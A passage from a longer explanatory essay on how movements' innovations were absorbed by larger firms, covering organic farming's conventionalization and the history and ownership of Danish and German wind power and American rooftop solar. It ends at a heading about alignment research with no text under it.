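| Profit when rent is 1,500 and salad prices fall by 10% | –500 | –400 |

At a rent of $500 an acre, both growers make money, but the salad grower makes three times as much, so others copy her and bid for land. Once the rent reaches $1,500, she earns only what the mixed grower used to earn, and he loses $500 an acre. He could switch to salad, but as more growers do that, its price falls, and a 10% drop is enough to wipe out her profit too. Rents may eventually come down, but anyone with a long lease or a mortgage still owes the old amount and has to farm harder to pay it. That can mean growing more crops a year on the same field, giving less time to soil-building plants, and buying compost instead of making it on the farm.

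The mixed grower's other option is to sell directly to the people who eat his vegetables. If he can get $7,000 for what a wholesaler buys for $6,000, he makes his old profit at the new rent, not counting the hours he spends at the market stall.

Buck and colleagues found that when large mechanised farms began to grow baby salad greens, many small farms could no longer make money from that crop. The small farms that did well sold at farmers' markets, by subscription or to restaurants. One twenty-four-acre farm near San Francisco delivered purple Peruvian potatoes and unusual beets to an expensive restaurant in the city. Buck and colleagues used the term "bifurcation" for this division between mass producers of a few profitable crops and small growers of many.

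Nobody tracked rents, so the seventy interviews cannot show how much organic farming raised land prices, though they can show why a lettuce company bought certified land. In the mid-1990s organic produce was less than 1% of the American produce market. Conventional vegetables, vineyards and housing must have set most of the price of Californian land, so an organic grower would have faced high rents even if no large company had become interested in organic food. This is consistent with Guthman's account, since she also blames California's long history of specialised crops and low-paid immigrant labour. But it means the argument about land prices should be weaker where land is cheap.

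Guthman also thought growers could not resist the pressure through good intentions alone. Organic growers had relied on the premium to pay for better farming, and the premium was shrinking. In *Organic agriculture at a crossroads*, UC Santa Cruz's announcement of her book, she argued that public subsidies would have to cover part of the cost because farmers, workers and shoppers could not pay all of it.

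### Converts and buyouts

Guthman said that much of organic farming's growth had "come from within", and she called the popular account, in which big food companies arrived from outside and took over, a misconception. The organic businesses Earthbound Farm and Pavich Family Farms recruited conventional growers to produce for them because they wanted more professionalism than the visionaries of the 1970s could offer. Other conventional farmers converted on their own in search of higher profits.

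The popular version is much more accurate about what happens after the harvest. Farming ties up land for months and exposes its owner to weather and pests, so large companies have good reason to leave it to others and make their money from washing, packing, processing and distribution. Buck and colleagues expected them to do this in organic food, and noted that many corporations were waiting for a single national standard before investing heavily.

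In *Consolidation in the North American Organic Food Processing Sector, 1997 to 2007*, Philip Howard (2009) used company reports, press releases and the trade press to show that most purchases of pioneering organic brands fell between 1997 and 2002, while USDA was drafting and phasing in the federal rule. In 1999, for example, General Mills bought Cascadian Farm, which had started as a collective farm in the 1970s, along with the tomato brand Muir Glen, for an estimated $70 million. The timing fits the prediction, though companies in nearly every industry were merging in the late 1990s.

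By 2007 a third of the 30 largest food processors in North America had bought an organic brand. In a 2020 statement on the Cornucopia Institute's *Consolidation in Organic*, Howard put the share at nearly all of the 30. He added that the deals had become larger, citing Danone's 2016 agreement to buy WhiteWave, the owner of Horizon Organic milk, for $12.5 billion. According to the trade site organic-market.info, the United States had 81 independent organic processors in 1995 and 15 a decade later. That count presumably covers only the original companies, because Howard records a second generation of start-ups, such as the chocolate maker Dagoba and the granola maker Bear Naked, which larger firms bought in 2006 and 2007.

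Few of these companies put their names on their organic packaging. General Mills prints its "G" on most of its products but left it off Cascadian Farm and Muir Glen, because an executive judged that the old names meant more to organic shoppers. That judgment had some basis, since Whole Foods refused to stock organic chicken sold under the name of the meat company Tyson but kept selling brands whose corporate owners were less visible.

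New owners sometimes changed the food as well. Coca-Cola owned the juice maker Odwalla, whose organic line disappeared from shops, and by one estimate the brand came to use less than 5% organic ingredients. But Earthbound Farm's parent company, a partnership with conventional produce firms, went from mixed to wholly organic production. Howard's record covers who owns the brands, but it omits many small regional processors and has little information on how the farms that supply the brands grow food.

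The change of ownership can still affect those farms. In 2021 Danone told 89 organic dairy farms in the north-eastern United States that it would stop buying their milk. The farms still qualified as organic, but few other companies in the region collected organic milk. Organic Valley, a farmer-owned cooperative, later offered places to most of them.

### Tests outside California

Researchers in other countries soon asked whether California was a special case. Brad Coombes and Hugh Campbell were the first to respond, with a 1998 study of New Zealand. Large firms there had contracted growers to produce organic food for export, while small growers supplied customers at home. The two groups farmed differently but seldom competed for the same buyers, so the large firms had not undermined the small farms. Rebecca Schewe later found New Zealand's organic dairy farms turning back towards family labour,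 which also did not fit the Californian pattern. In *Rethinking conventionalisation* (2021), Nikol and Jansen describe a similar division of markets in Mexico, where large producers contract directly with international buyers and small ones sell through networks such as fair trade, often under a shared certificate.

In Ontario, the crop seemed to matter more than the size of the farm. Alan Hall and Veronika Mogyorody (2001) surveyed and interviewed growers and found the clearest signs of conventionalization among those with field crops, which they could mechanise and export. Fruit and vegetable growers showed much less of it. Stewart Lockie and Darren Halpin (2005) surveyed Australian producers and found that people with a mixture of motives ran both large and small organic farms, without much polarisation. They objected in particular to the habit of assuming that small farms are the principled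 ones. In California, however, Guthman found that growers' ecological practices tended to get worse as farms got bigger.

In the largest of these surveys, Henning Best questioned 973 organic farmers in three regions of western Germany in 2004 and compared early converters with late ones. The newer farms were more specialised on average and slightly larger, and a few were very large. A growing share of their owners did not hold pro-environmental views, though most farmers in both groups still did. Best called this incipient conventionalization, which seems fair, because some of German organic farming was becoming more conventional but it had not divided into two sectors.

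Studies of dairy farmers suggest that entering organic farming can change the people who enter. Amy Guptill (2009) studied organic dairies in upstate New York and reported movement both towards the conventional model and away from it. For *Inside the Black Box of the Agricultural Treadmill* (2019), Kathryn Anderson interviewed 60 dairy farmers in California and Wisconsin, half of them members of Organic Valley. Many had distrusted organic farming until they converted, which they did for the price of the milk. Their greatest worry had been giving up antibiotics. Afterwards, many told her that their cows were healthier, and they became enthusiastic about grazing and preventing disease.

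Anderson calls this "organification". A member services director at Organic Valley guessed that it happens in about 80% of cases, but her cooperative recruits farmers, so she had good reason to be optimistic. Anderson's sample also probably misses many farmers who tried organic milk and gave it up. Even so, her study is good evidence that farmers who convert for profit do not always dilute the movement they join. These converts adopted the movement's view of cows, but most continued to reject environmentalism and deny climate change.

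The Philippine case departs furthest from California. Lisette Nikol and Kees Jansen combined an analysis of laws and policy documents with fieldwork, including interviews with 26 farmers in one village, Dao. Most belonged to the network of MASIPAG, an organisation of farmers and scientists that has bred rice to grow without synthetic inputs since the 1980s. Nikol and Jansen distinguish four ways in which organic farming has developed in the country:

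1. Large exporters grow crops for foreign markets and use international certifiers.
2. A government programme encourages small, market-oriented farms to buy certified seed and organic fertiliser, specialise, and pay for an outside certifier.
3. Smallholders feed their families first, sell what is left locally, and vouch for one another's methods.
4. Poorer farmers, who also need wages from other work, use organic methods mainly because they cost less and spread risk.

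In the Philippines, the dispute was over which small farmers organic policy should serve. Big farms had not pushed out an older group of small organic farms. The Organic Agriculture Act of 2010 recognised only certificates from outside certifiers, which most small organic farmers could not afford. In 2017 these certifiers had certified 85 operators, while MASIPAG said it had reached 30,000 small farmers. Farmers who relied on one another's inspections had to avoid the word "organic" after temporary recognition of their system ended in 2016, until the law accepted it in 2020.

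Farmers in Dao fit neither the government's model nor MASIPAG's. Many grew organic rice and corn for their households but used synthetic fertiliser on the carrots or chilli they sold, because organic ones fell short of middlemen's standards for size, colour and taste and sold for less. Landslides after a typhoon in 2008 buried many rice fields in infertile mud, and the affected farmers went back to synthetic fertiliser for years. Most of these farms would fail an organic inspection, but the farmers had still become less dependent on the inputs that had put villagers into debt.

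Nikol and Jansen nevertheless defend Guthman against her critics. They point out that she and her colleagues mentioned bifurcation almost in passing, and mainly argued that large growers change the prices and land costs that small growers face. Finding many kinds of farm in Australia or the Philippines does not refute that argument. Even a good one-time survey like Best's is of little use in testing it, because it shows who farms organically but not whether newcomers have made life harder for the farmers already there. Finding that out would require tracking the same farms, including their rents and prices, for a decade or so.

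The evidence for a sharp split between two sectors is therefore strongest for Californian vegetables. In New Zealand and Mexico, large and small producers mostly sell in separate markets, and in Ontario, Australia and Germany the differences are real but gradual. Expensive land and a large city with many willing customers probably explain much of what Buck and colleagues saw in 1995.

### A movement without a size limit

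In some industries, small producers have kept part of the market because large firms compete for the average customer and leave niche markets to specialists. Sociologists call this resource partitioning. In *Paradise Sold*, Sikavica and Pozner (2013) examined why it had worked for small breweries and radio stations in the United States but had broken down in organic farming. They compared existing studies of beer and radio with a history of the organic movement that drew on archives, interviews and USDA statistics.

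Their answer is that the breweries and radio stations defined themselves by their small size. American brewers define a microbrewery as one that makes no more than 15,000 barrels a year, and the rules for low-power radio limit a station's reach to about three and a half miles. A company that outgrows the limit is no longer the kind of company its customers wanted. Existing producers therefore cannot simply expand when demand rises, and the market needs more small ones. Drinkers also help enforce the distinction, and beer enthusiasts were disappointed to learn that a large brewer made one of their favourites.

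Early organic farmers opposed industrial agriculture, and most of them ran small farms, but they defined organic farming by its methods, so a large farm could qualify. In the 1980s some conventional farmers in financial trouble stopped using pesticides to save money, found that they could sell their crops at a premium, and told others. They could truthfully call their methods organic. Casual shoppers, who came to outnumber the committed ones, had no reason to object to large farms and no easy way to tell which produce came from them. The newcomers then sold to the small farms' buyers at lower prices.

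Sikavica and Pozner reject the idea that federal law, rather than the movement, let the large farms in. They argue that the definition of organic was already loose when the government wrote it into law. The 1990 act doesn't mention farm size, which partly supports their view. But the national seal also opened supermarkets in every state to large suppliers, so the law probably did more than record a defeat that had already happened.

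A size limit is also weaker protection than it looks, as craft beer shows. After 2010, the Brewers Association raised its ceiling for a "craft" brewer from two million barrels to six million, which allowed one of its largest members to stay. Big brewers bought successful small ones, so they could profit from the definition without meeting it. In farming, a limit would also have discouraged large producers from going organic. If an organic farm could not exceed, say, a hundred acres, the carrot company would have had no reason to stop spraying 1,500 of its acres.

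Some farmers have since tried to build in a size limit. Sikavica and Pozner describe a "micro eco-farming" movement whose members work plots from backyards up to about 25 acres and mostly don't want organic certification. Sikavica and Pozner tentatively suggested that the movement might restore a separate market for small growers, but it had few members. The soil-based labels that arose after 2017 have had more success with farmers, but like organic certification, they are based on farming method rather than farm size.

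### What grew and what did not

Organic food sales rose from $4.3 billion in 1998 to $16.7 billion in 2006, according to Howard. The Organic Center's *Organic's Best Honored at "An Organic Night Out with Sprouts and Friends"* (2025) puts the American organic industry, including some non-food products, at $70 billion a year. Organic food now accounts for roughly 6% of American food spending, up from less than 1% in 1998.

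Certified land has grown much less steadily. The figures below are from USDA. Sikavica and Pozner reproduce those up to 2008, and the 2021 figures come from the department's organic survey. The counts are only roughly comparable, and the last column is simple division.

| Year | Certified acres | Certified farms | Acres per farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 935,000 | 3,587 | 261 |
| 2002 | 1.93 million | 7,323 | 263 |
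| 2005 | 4.05 million | 8,493 | 477 |
| 2008 | 4.82 million | 12,941 | 372 |
| 2021 | 4.9 million | 17,445 | 281 |

Sikavica and Pozner concluded that the farms entering organic agriculture between 2002 and 2007 were larger than the existing ones, because acreage grew by 123% and the number of farms by only 55%. That was true on average, but in 2006 certified acreage fell by more than a million acres while the number of farms rose by nearly a thousand, which only a handful of enormous holdings, presumably ranches, could have caused. The average organic farm in 2021 was close to the size it had been in 1992. Acreage is also a poor measure of concentration, because ten acres of salad can earn more than a thousand acres of rangeland. Older income data show a few big farms among many tiny ones. In California in the early 1990s, 64% of registered organic growers took in less than $10,000 a year,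 and fewer than 1% took in more than $1 million.

Certified organic land is still only about half a percent of American farmland, and its area has barely changed since 2008, although organic sales have more than doubled. Imports, higher prices and more processed food presumably account for most of the difference. In 1995 the head of the Organic Farming Research Foundation expected organic production to reach 10% of the country's agricultural economy soon after the federal rule took effect. In 2021 certified farms sold about $11 billion of goods, less than 3% of all US farm sales.

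Direct sales, which Guthman describes as a refuge for small growers, also grew, but from a small base. Howard counts 1,755 farmers' markets in the United States in 1994 and 4,385 in 2006. The number of farms selling by subscription rose from none in 1984 to about 2,000 in 2007. Together these two channels brought in less than 5% of organic food sales, so they could support many small farms but not most of the industry.

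The best evidence on pesticides comes from Kern County, in the south of California's Central Valley, where farms are large and growers must report what they spray. Ashley Larsen and colleagues (2021) identified about 9,000 organic fields there between 2013 and 2019. An organic field was about 30 percentage points less likely than a comparable conventional one to receive any pesticide. Among treated fields, organic and conventional ones received about the same amount on average, though this varied a lot by crop. Organic farming therefore reduced pesticide use even on the kind of farm that critics of conventionalization have in mind, mostly because more organic fields received none.

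The price premium for organic food fell for some products but not for others. When Walmart expanded its organic range in 2006, it aimed to charge only 10% more than for conventional food. USDA economists who tracked supermarket prices from 2004 to 2010 found that the premium on organic spinach had dropped to about 7% by 2010, while organic eggs still cost about 82% more than conventional ones. For most of the other foods they tracked, the premium rose and fell without a clear trend. Large growers had moved into salad crops such as spinach early, so the drop in its premium fits the argument about competition well. Shoppers gained from cheaper spinach, but Guthman observed that retail prices bear little relation to what farmers receive.

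The gains were least clear for farm workers. Workers on organic farms are less likely to handle synthetic pesticides, which Buck and colleagues thought was perhaps the most important benefit. But growers who do not use herbicides need people to pull weeds by hand, often bending over for hours. When California restricted hand weeding in 2004 to protect workers' backs, it exempted organic farms, whose owners had lobbied for this.

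Good comparisons of wages on organic and conventional farms are scarce. Buck and two colleagues already had trouble making them in 1995 because organic farmers were reluctant to discuss wages. One of those colleagues, Christy Getz, later helped survey organic growers in California and found lukewarm support at best for adding working conditions to the organic standard. Most of the state's organic growers were small, so large producers weren't solely responsible for the weak support.

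## How wind and solar power were redesigned to fit the existing grid

Organic farmers can plant carrots without changing anything on the conventional farm next door, but anyone who wants to sell electricity from a wind turbine has to connect it to a grid that engineers designed around a few large power stations. Supply on that grid must match demand from moment to moment. The Danish wind power movement kept much of its turbine design through fifty years of growth, even after some of the world's largest engineering companies adopted it, but the cooperatives that owned many of the early turbines did much worse.

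### A turbine that needed the grid

Denmark ran mostly on imported oil when the 1973 embargo began. Its electricity companies had been preparing for nuclear power since the 1950s and presented it as the obvious answer. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, quotes the director of their association telling opponents that they could discuss as much as they liked, "but nuclear power you will get". The opponents needed to show that an alternative existed. Sympathetic scientists at Denmark's Academy of Technical Sciences calculated how wind might contribute to the national supply and proposed official tests, while other people built turbines.

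In the mid-1970s, Christian Riisager, a carpenter who mainly wanted to reduce his electricity bill, built a wind turbine and connected it to the grid without asking anyone. His meter ran backwards, and the connection caused no damage in the neighbourhood. He then asked the local utility for permission. Gipe and Möllerström (2022) warn in *An overview of the history of wind turbine development* that the story may be apocryphal. But the utilities did have to decide what to do about turbines like his, because their rules covered only central power plants. Their association wrote guidelines that let owners connect a turbine and sell its power at a modest price.

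Between 1975 and 1978, the staff and students of the Tvind School, on the west coast of Jutland, built what was then the largest wind turbine in the world to prove that Denmark could do without nuclear power. They used a ship's propeller shaft, a gearbox from a Swedish copper mine and a generator from a paper mill. The local grid could not take the turbine's full output, so the school used half of it for heating.

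The Tvind team's most important contribution was a way of fastening the blades, which are hard to attach because the whole load passes through the root. The German engineer Ulrich Hütter had solved the problem decades earlier by running continuous strands of fibreglass down the blade and wrapping them around the bolt holes. The team adapted his method, used it on a small blade as well as the giant ones, and shared the design. A young entrepreneur, Erik Grove-Nielsen, bought the mould and began selling blades in 1977. By 1981 some twenty manufacturers in four countries were using blades of his design.

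In 1978 a group of activists and engineers in north-west Jutland put his blades on a 22-kilowatt turbine, enough for perhaps ten homes. They bought nearly everything else off the shelf, including an induction generator, which is essentially an electric motor turned by the blades. This kind of generator needs current from the grid to work, and the grid's frequency holds it at an almost constant speed. The steady speed also protected the turbine in strong winds, because when the wind rises but the blades cannot turn faster, the air meets them at a steeper angle until they stall and lose lift. The builders could therefore do without machinery for adjusting the blades, but they relied on the grid to limit the turbine's speed, so a turbine that lost its connection had nothing to stop it from speeding up.

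That autumn two turbines with Grove-Nielsen's blades ran too fast and destroyed themselves. He stopped production until he and two other builders had developed blade tips that swung out and slowed the rotor if it exceeded a set speed. They took the idea from a turbine that the utility engineer Johannes Juul had built at Gedser in the 1950s.

The Danish builders did much of the redesign that Hess's sequence leaves to large firms. They did it years before any large company was interested, because they wanted to sell power to the grid. Most North American builders of the time were making machines for households that wanted to produce their own electricity, and according to Gipe and Möllerström they didn't imagine turbines that could supply a whole community.

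### Large budgets and small turbines

The American and German governments hired aerospace companies to build very large turbines for utilities. According to *Bricolage versus breakthrough* (Garud and Karnøe, 2003), the United States spent about $486 million on wind research between 1974 and 1992 and set aside three-quarters of it for large machines. None of the money produced a viable turbine. Sovacool (2012) calculates that American spending from 1975 to 1988 was twenty times Denmark's, yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers had supplied 45% of the world's wind capacity.

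Gipe and Möllerström list how long the large machines of the period ran.

| Turbine | Builder | Power (kW) | Operating hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-1, United States | General Electric | 2,000 | None on record |
| Growian, Germany | MAN | 3,000 | 420 |
| Mod-2, California | Boeing | 2,500 | 8,658 |
| Mod-5b, United States | Boeing | 3,200 | 20,561 |
| Nibe B, Denmark | State programme | 630 | 29,400 |
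| Tjæreborg, Denmark | A utility | 2,000 | 44,000 |
| Tvind, Denmark | School and volunteers | 1,000 | 103,000 |

NASA, which managed the American programme, moved on to larger turbines before it had fixed the small ones. Its first turbine was noisy because the blades passed through the disturbed air behind the tower. General Electric kept that layout in the Mod-1, and the noise disturbed people in the valleys below. Each large turbine also needed special parts and equipment, so a breakdown took a long time to repair and took a lot of capacity offline. A jet may need more than five hours of maintenance labour for every hour it flies, but a turbine has to run for months with almost none. Danish manufacturers, which had previously made farm machinery, built turbines that were at least twice as heavy as most American ones relative to the area their blades swept.

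Garud and Karnøe call the Danish approach "bricolage", which means building with whatever is at hand, and the American approach "breakthrough". In Denmark, many people contributed to a shared design, and their contributions built up momentum that also limited what later participants could do. Grove-Nielsen, for example, made his rotors turn clockwise, partly to distinguish them from Riisager's, and nearly all large turbines still turn that way.

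Denmark had good engineers as well as tinkerers. Helge Petersen, of the national laboratory at Risø, designed the Tvind blades in his spare time, according to Tvindkraft's *A trailblazing windmill*. The state opened a test centre at Risø in the late 1970s, and buyers could claim a subsidy only for turbines the centre had approved. How We Get to Next, an online magazine, describes how the centre's staff turned academic theory into practical advice, including which truck axles to use. *Changing the view of wind power development* (2011) argues that science-based research was decisive for the Danish industry's long-term success.

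Terry Mehrkam's case supports the critics. He built turbines in his backyard in Pennsylvania while Riisager was building his in Denmark, but he had no test centre and few skilled people to learn from. His turbines ran too fast and lacked proper brakes, and he died trying to stop one. Individual ingenuity was therefore not enough. The Danish state programme did much better than the American one with a small fraction of the money, probably because Denmark started small, shared designs and tested them independently. It is hard to say which of the three mattered most, since Denmark did them all at once.

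### What the industry kept and what it changed

Vestas, a farm equipment maker, bought the rights to one of the small builders' turbines around 1980 and sold thousands of 15-metre machines based on it. California's tax subsidies then created a boom, and by the late 1980s Danish companies had installed more than 4,600 turbines there. When the American subsidies ended, the market collapsed and several Danish manufacturers went bankrupt. Bonus, a former irrigation company, survived and became part of Siemens in 2004. General Electric, whose Mod-1 had failed, bought technology from the German manufacturer Tacke instead of returning to an American design.

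The small firms fared much as Hess would predict, but their design survived better. Manufacturers gradually enlarged the turbines, from 22 to 55 kilowatts by 1981 and to several thousand today, while keeping the three blades facing into the wind and the motor that turns them towards it.

Early wind turbines turned at one speed and, under the utilities' rules, disconnected themselves whenever something went wrong on the network. This did no harm while turbines were few, but once they supplied a large part of a region's power, a brief fault could have disconnected all of them and caused a blackout. In 2003 the German network operator E.ON began to require large wind farms to stay connected through short drops in voltage and help restore it, and other operators adopted similar rules. Manufacturers met these rules with electronics that separate the speed of the rotor from the frequency of the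 grid, and with blades that adjust continuously. These changes made turbines much better, but village workshops could no longer build them.

Karnøe stresses that the grid had to change too. An operator can order more power from a coal plant but not from the wind, so a system built on central plants and customers who don't adjust their use needs standby power, which makes wind look expensive. He argues that any estimate of wind's value depends on the assumed grid, because the same turbine is worth more with more transmission lines, storage and flexible demand. During the 1990s Denmark built many local plants that produced both heat and power, which he says suited wind well, and wind's share of the country's electricity rose from 2% to 15%. In 2019 wind generation equaled about half of Denmark's electricity consumption.

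His argument is sound but incomplete, because a fair comparison has to include the cost of the new grid. A grid that suits wind also doesn't have to be local. Denmark balances its wind partly by trading power with Norway and Sweden, which can store energy in their reservoirs, and no village could build the cables this requires. The utilities had accepted small turbines in the early 1980s partly because there were too few to matter, and by the time there were many, wind power needed large institutions.

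### From cooperatives to farmers and investors

Early wind cooperatives usually began with a public meeting, often before anyone had chosen a site. Any local resident could join, and each member had one vote regardless of how many shares they held. The tax rules also favoured local owners. Wind-Works' *Community-Owned Wind Development in Germany, Denmark, and the Netherlands* explains that a family paid no tax on its income from a turbine in its own or a neighbouring municipality if its shares covered no more than 150% of its own electricity use. A household that used 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year could hold shares equivalent to 9,000 without paying tax on the income.

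This limit suited small turbines. A 55-kilowatt machine on a good site produces roughly 120,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so about fourteen households could own it. A modern 4,000-kilowatt turbine produces around a hundred times as much and would need more than a thousand households. Cooperatives that large are possible, but one enthusiast cannot organise them in a few evenings. The IEA's *Denmark community ownership of renewables* reports that 8,650 Danes raised €23 million for half of the Middelgrunden wind farm off Copenhagen, while the municipal utility owned the rest.

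Between 1985 and 2000, the government loosened the ownership rules while turbines got larger and planning rules tightened. *Ownership Models for Renewable Smart Energy Systems* (2021), by Leire Gorroño-Albizu, a researcher at Aalborg University, traces how ownership changed. It counts both cooperatives and individuals, who were mainly farmers, as citizen owners. The last German row below covers all renewable energy, not only wind.

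| Country and period | Citizen ownership |
|---|---|
| Denmark, 1985–94 | Local cooperatives installed the largest share of onshore wind |
| Denmark, 2008–16 | Citizens installed 61% of new onshore capacity |
| Denmark, 2016 | Citizens owned 68% of all onshore capacity |
| Denmark, 2019–20 | Citizens installed 11% of new onshore capacity |
| Germany, 2012 | Citizens owned 50.4% of onshore wind capacity |
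| Germany, 2010 to 2019 | Private individuals and farmers went from about 51% to 40% of all renewable capacity |

The Danish figures are estimates, because the ownership registers are incomplete. Gorroño-Albizu estimates that between 30% and 57% of capacity was individually owned in 2016. Even so, the figures show that farmers and small partnerships, in which votes depend on shares, took over from cooperatives before utilities and investors did, in the second half of the 1990s. Three in five jointly owned citizen wind companies have five members or fewer. Citizens' share of new projects fell sharply only after Denmark introduced auctions in 2018, in which developers compete for support by offering the lowest price. The onshore figures also exclude wind farms at sea, which made up more than a quarter of Danish capacity in 2020 and mostly belong to large companies.

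A farmer who owns a turbine alone counts as a citizen owner, but his neighbours see and hear it and earn nothing from it. In 2012 the Danish municipality of Thisted rejected six of seven turbine applications after strong local protests. The applications involved about 40 turbines and about 20 local shareholders. In 2017 protests led to the cancellation of roughly 305 megawatts of projects across Denmark, about as much as the country planned to add each year.

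The government had tried to prevent this. From 2009, developers had to offer at least a fifth of the shares in each new project to people living nearby. Gorroño-Albizu describes how the rule failed. Developers often set high prices, a few residents bought many shares while most neighbours bought none, and the buyers had little say in decisions. In a report on the Danish experience, the Ecologic Institute tentatively concluded that local investors had become more interested in returns than in benefits for the community. The government has since replaced the offer of shares with a small annual payment to close neighbours and a fund for the municipality, neither of which gives residents a vote in the project.

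Other owners have had more success. In Hvide Sande, a fishing port, a local foundation and a cooperative of about 400 residents put up three turbines in 2011 to help pay for a larger harbour. The town's customer-owned heating company later bought all three. A utility can therefore be a community owner if its customers or the municipality control it, as they do in much of Denmark.

### Ten residents and a developer

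Germany tried to protect citizen ownership when it introduced auctions for onshore wind in 2017. German law had guaranteed wind producers a minimum price since 1991, so a village group that raised the money knew roughly what it would earn. Under an auction, the group might lose. Developers normally pay for wildlife surveys and a building permit before bidding, which can cost several hundred thousand euros. A village with one project cannot spread that loss across other projects, as a company with thirty can.

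Parliament therefore gave easier terms to "citizen energy companies". To qualify, a company needed at least ten private individuals as voting members. People who had lived in the district for at least a year had to hold most of the votes, and no member could hold more than 10%.

| | Other bidders | Citizen energy companies |
|---|---|---|
| Building permit | Before the auction | After the auction |
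| Time to build | 30 months | 54 months |
| Deposit when bidding | €30 per kilowatt | €15 per kilowatt |
| Price received | Their own bid | The highest winning bid |

Citizen energy companies won more than 90% of the capacity in each of the three rounds that year, about 2,800 megawatts in all. But after the August round, the Federal Network Agency, which ran the auctions, traced 37 of the 67 winning bids, with almost two-thirds of the capacity, to a single project developer. The trade press identified it as UKA, a company from Saxony.

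The definition specified who held the votes, but not who found the site, lent the money or built the wind farm. A developer could therefore help ten residents set up a company and do everything else under contract. This was legal, and the residents may have benefited. It also put pressure on other developers to do the same, because they lost the better terms if they bid in their own names. In November, citizen companies made 60 of the 61 winning bids.

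The extra time to build probably helped bidders more than the lower deposit. A bidder with 54 months could base its price on a turbine that no manufacturer yet sold and that it expected to be cheaper. The average winning price fell from 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in May to 3.8 cents in November. This made the auctions look successful, but many of the projects had no permit, and a bidder whose guess proved wrong could give up the deposit and abandon the project.

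Parliament quickly corrected the rule, suspending the permit exemption in mid-2017 for the start of 2018 and later extending the suspension. In February 2018, when everyone needed a permit, citizen companies won only about a fifth of the capacity. Onshore construction fell from a record 5,300 megawatts in 2017 to about 1,100 in 2019. Lawsuits and a shortage of permits were important causes, but the projects that won in 2017 and were not built made the drop worse.

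Real village groups lost the exemption along with the developers who had used it. Since 2023, German law has let citizen companies build projects of up to 18 megawatts without an auction, but it defines these companies more strictly. They need at least 50 members, and people from the surrounding area must hold three-quarters of the votes. This makes a front company harder to organise, but a developer can still do most of the work on the project. The organic rule did not cover ownership. Germany's law did, but the votes and addresses it relied on proved easy to arrange as well as easy to check.

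### Rooftop solar and rival industries

American utilities have been less welcoming to small producers than Danish ones were to Riisager. In most states, net metering let households with solar panels send spare power to the grid in return for a credit on their bill at the full retail price. The utility lost a sale, still had to maintain the wires, and could usually have bought the same power for much less from a large plant. Hess describes how utilities mobilised to restrict or end net metering. They argued that customers without panels, who tend to be poorer, would pay more towards the grid. The concern is reasonable, though researchers disagree about the size of the effect and utilities had their own profits to protect.

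Solar advocates could not have matched the utilities' money and lobbyists on their own, but powerful companies from other industries sided with them. Hess calls this "countervailing industrial power." These companies became involved through third-party ownership, in which a company puts panels on a family's roof, keeps ownership of them, and either leases them to the family or sells it the power.

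This arrangement worked partly because of the tax system. The federal tax credit was 30% of the cost, so a $20,000 system earned $6,000, which was of little use to a family that owed $2,000 in tax. A bank that financed thousands of systems could use all the credits. In 2011, Google put $280 million into a fund for SolarCity, the largest installer. By the middle of the decade, outside companies owned most new home systems.

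At the end of 2015 Nevada regulators sharply cut what solar households earned for their spare power, and SolarCity and its rival Sunrun stopped selling there. The companies and local campaigners fought the decision together, and in 2017 the legislature restored most of the credit. The campaigners would probably have lost alone. But the companies were also absorbing the movement's technology, since many of the households they defended did not own their panels and were customers of solar companies on twenty-year contracts.

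Hess also notes that a few utilities, such as Green Mountain Power in Vermont, adopted the new models of ownership. Elsewhere, utilities have won back some of what they had lost. California, the largest market, cut the value of exported solar power by about three-quarters for new customers in 2023. Federal tax law now also favours companies over households. Under a July 2025 law, the credit for families who buy their own panels ended that December, but companies that lease panels to families can generally still claim one for systems they install by the end of 2027.

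### Does ownership matter?

Many campaigners would regard a leased solar panel as half a victory at most. Since about 2010 some have organised under the name "energy democracy". *Political power and renewable energy futures* (Burke and Stephens, 2018) traces the idea to the anti-nuclear and local energy groups of the 1970s. Its advocates want communities or public bodies to own and control energy systems, and they oppose "renewable energy by any means necessary". They argue that a transition run by the existing companies would reproduce existing inequalities, and would also fail because those companies will resist cutting fossil fuels unless somebody takes power away from them.

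The best-supported benefit of local ownership is greater public acceptance. At the Danish harbour of Hanstholm, residents strongly opposed a commercial wind project but broadly accepted a later one that a local foundation ran for the common good. Gorroño-Albizu describes several such cases but notes that ownership is only one of many influences on acceptance. Citizens have also supplied a lot of capital, as the German and Danish figures show.

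*What is Energy Democracy?*, a review of the literature up to 2017, found that campaign groups rather than academics had developed the term "energy democracy", and that they used it vaguely. Some writers focus on ownership, but others point out that owning a share does not necessarily give people any control, which was also the weakness of the Danish share offer. According to the review, people with money and their own homes can also take part much more easily than others.

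Wind and solar power have become much cheaper, mostly because turbines and panels are manufactured in huge volumes. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that between 2010 and 2024 the average cost of power fell by about 70% for new onshore wind farms and about 90% for new large solar plants. Defenders of corporate ownership usually credit large companies with lower costs and faster growth, but a cooperative can buy the same turbines and panels as an investor. The case for corporate ownership should rest on the savings large projects make on permits, cranes and grid connections, and on access to capital, since offshore wind farms cost billions. These advantages are smaller than the overall fall in cost.

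Renewable energy can grow fast without community ownership, which is evidence against the stronger claim of energy democracy. Gorroño-Albizu notes that citizen ownership of onshore wind is negligible in Britain and Spain. Yet wind supplied about 30% of Britain's electricity in 2024 and nearly a quarter of Spain's. China has built far more wind power than any other country, mostly through state-owned companies that are not democratically controlled. Burke and Stephens acknowledge that local conflicts have delayed many projects, so this may seem an odd time to ask for more democracy, but they argue that public control and faster building can support each other. Denmark's protests make that plausible for wind farms on land, where neighbours can stop a project, but it is much less convincing for wind farms far out at sea.

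European Union directives of 2018 and 2019 still give the movement some legal support. They require member states to recognise energy communities, groups of citizens, small firms or local authorities that jointly produce, share or sell energy. The European Commission also set a goal of at least one energy community in every municipality of more than 10,000 people by 2025. Germany has about a thousand energy cooperatives, while several countries in eastern Europe have hardly any. *Social Innovation in Community Energy in Europe* (Hewitt, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eight countries and concluded that the transition still happened mainly through multinational companies, and that official enthusiasm for energy communities did not extend to giving citizens real power.

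The newest energy communities fit the grid even more closely than Riisager's turbine did. Italy aims to add 5,000 megawatts through such communities by the end of 2027, but had reached only a small fraction of that by the start of 2026. Members keep their ordinary electricity suppliers. A state company compares how much the community's panels produced in each hour with how much its members used in the same part of the network, and pays a bonus on the amount that matches. Since June 2026 German households have also been able to sell solar power to their neighbours over public lines, but they still pay the normal network charges and, like the Italian members, have no say over the grid.

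## How alignment research became part of AI products

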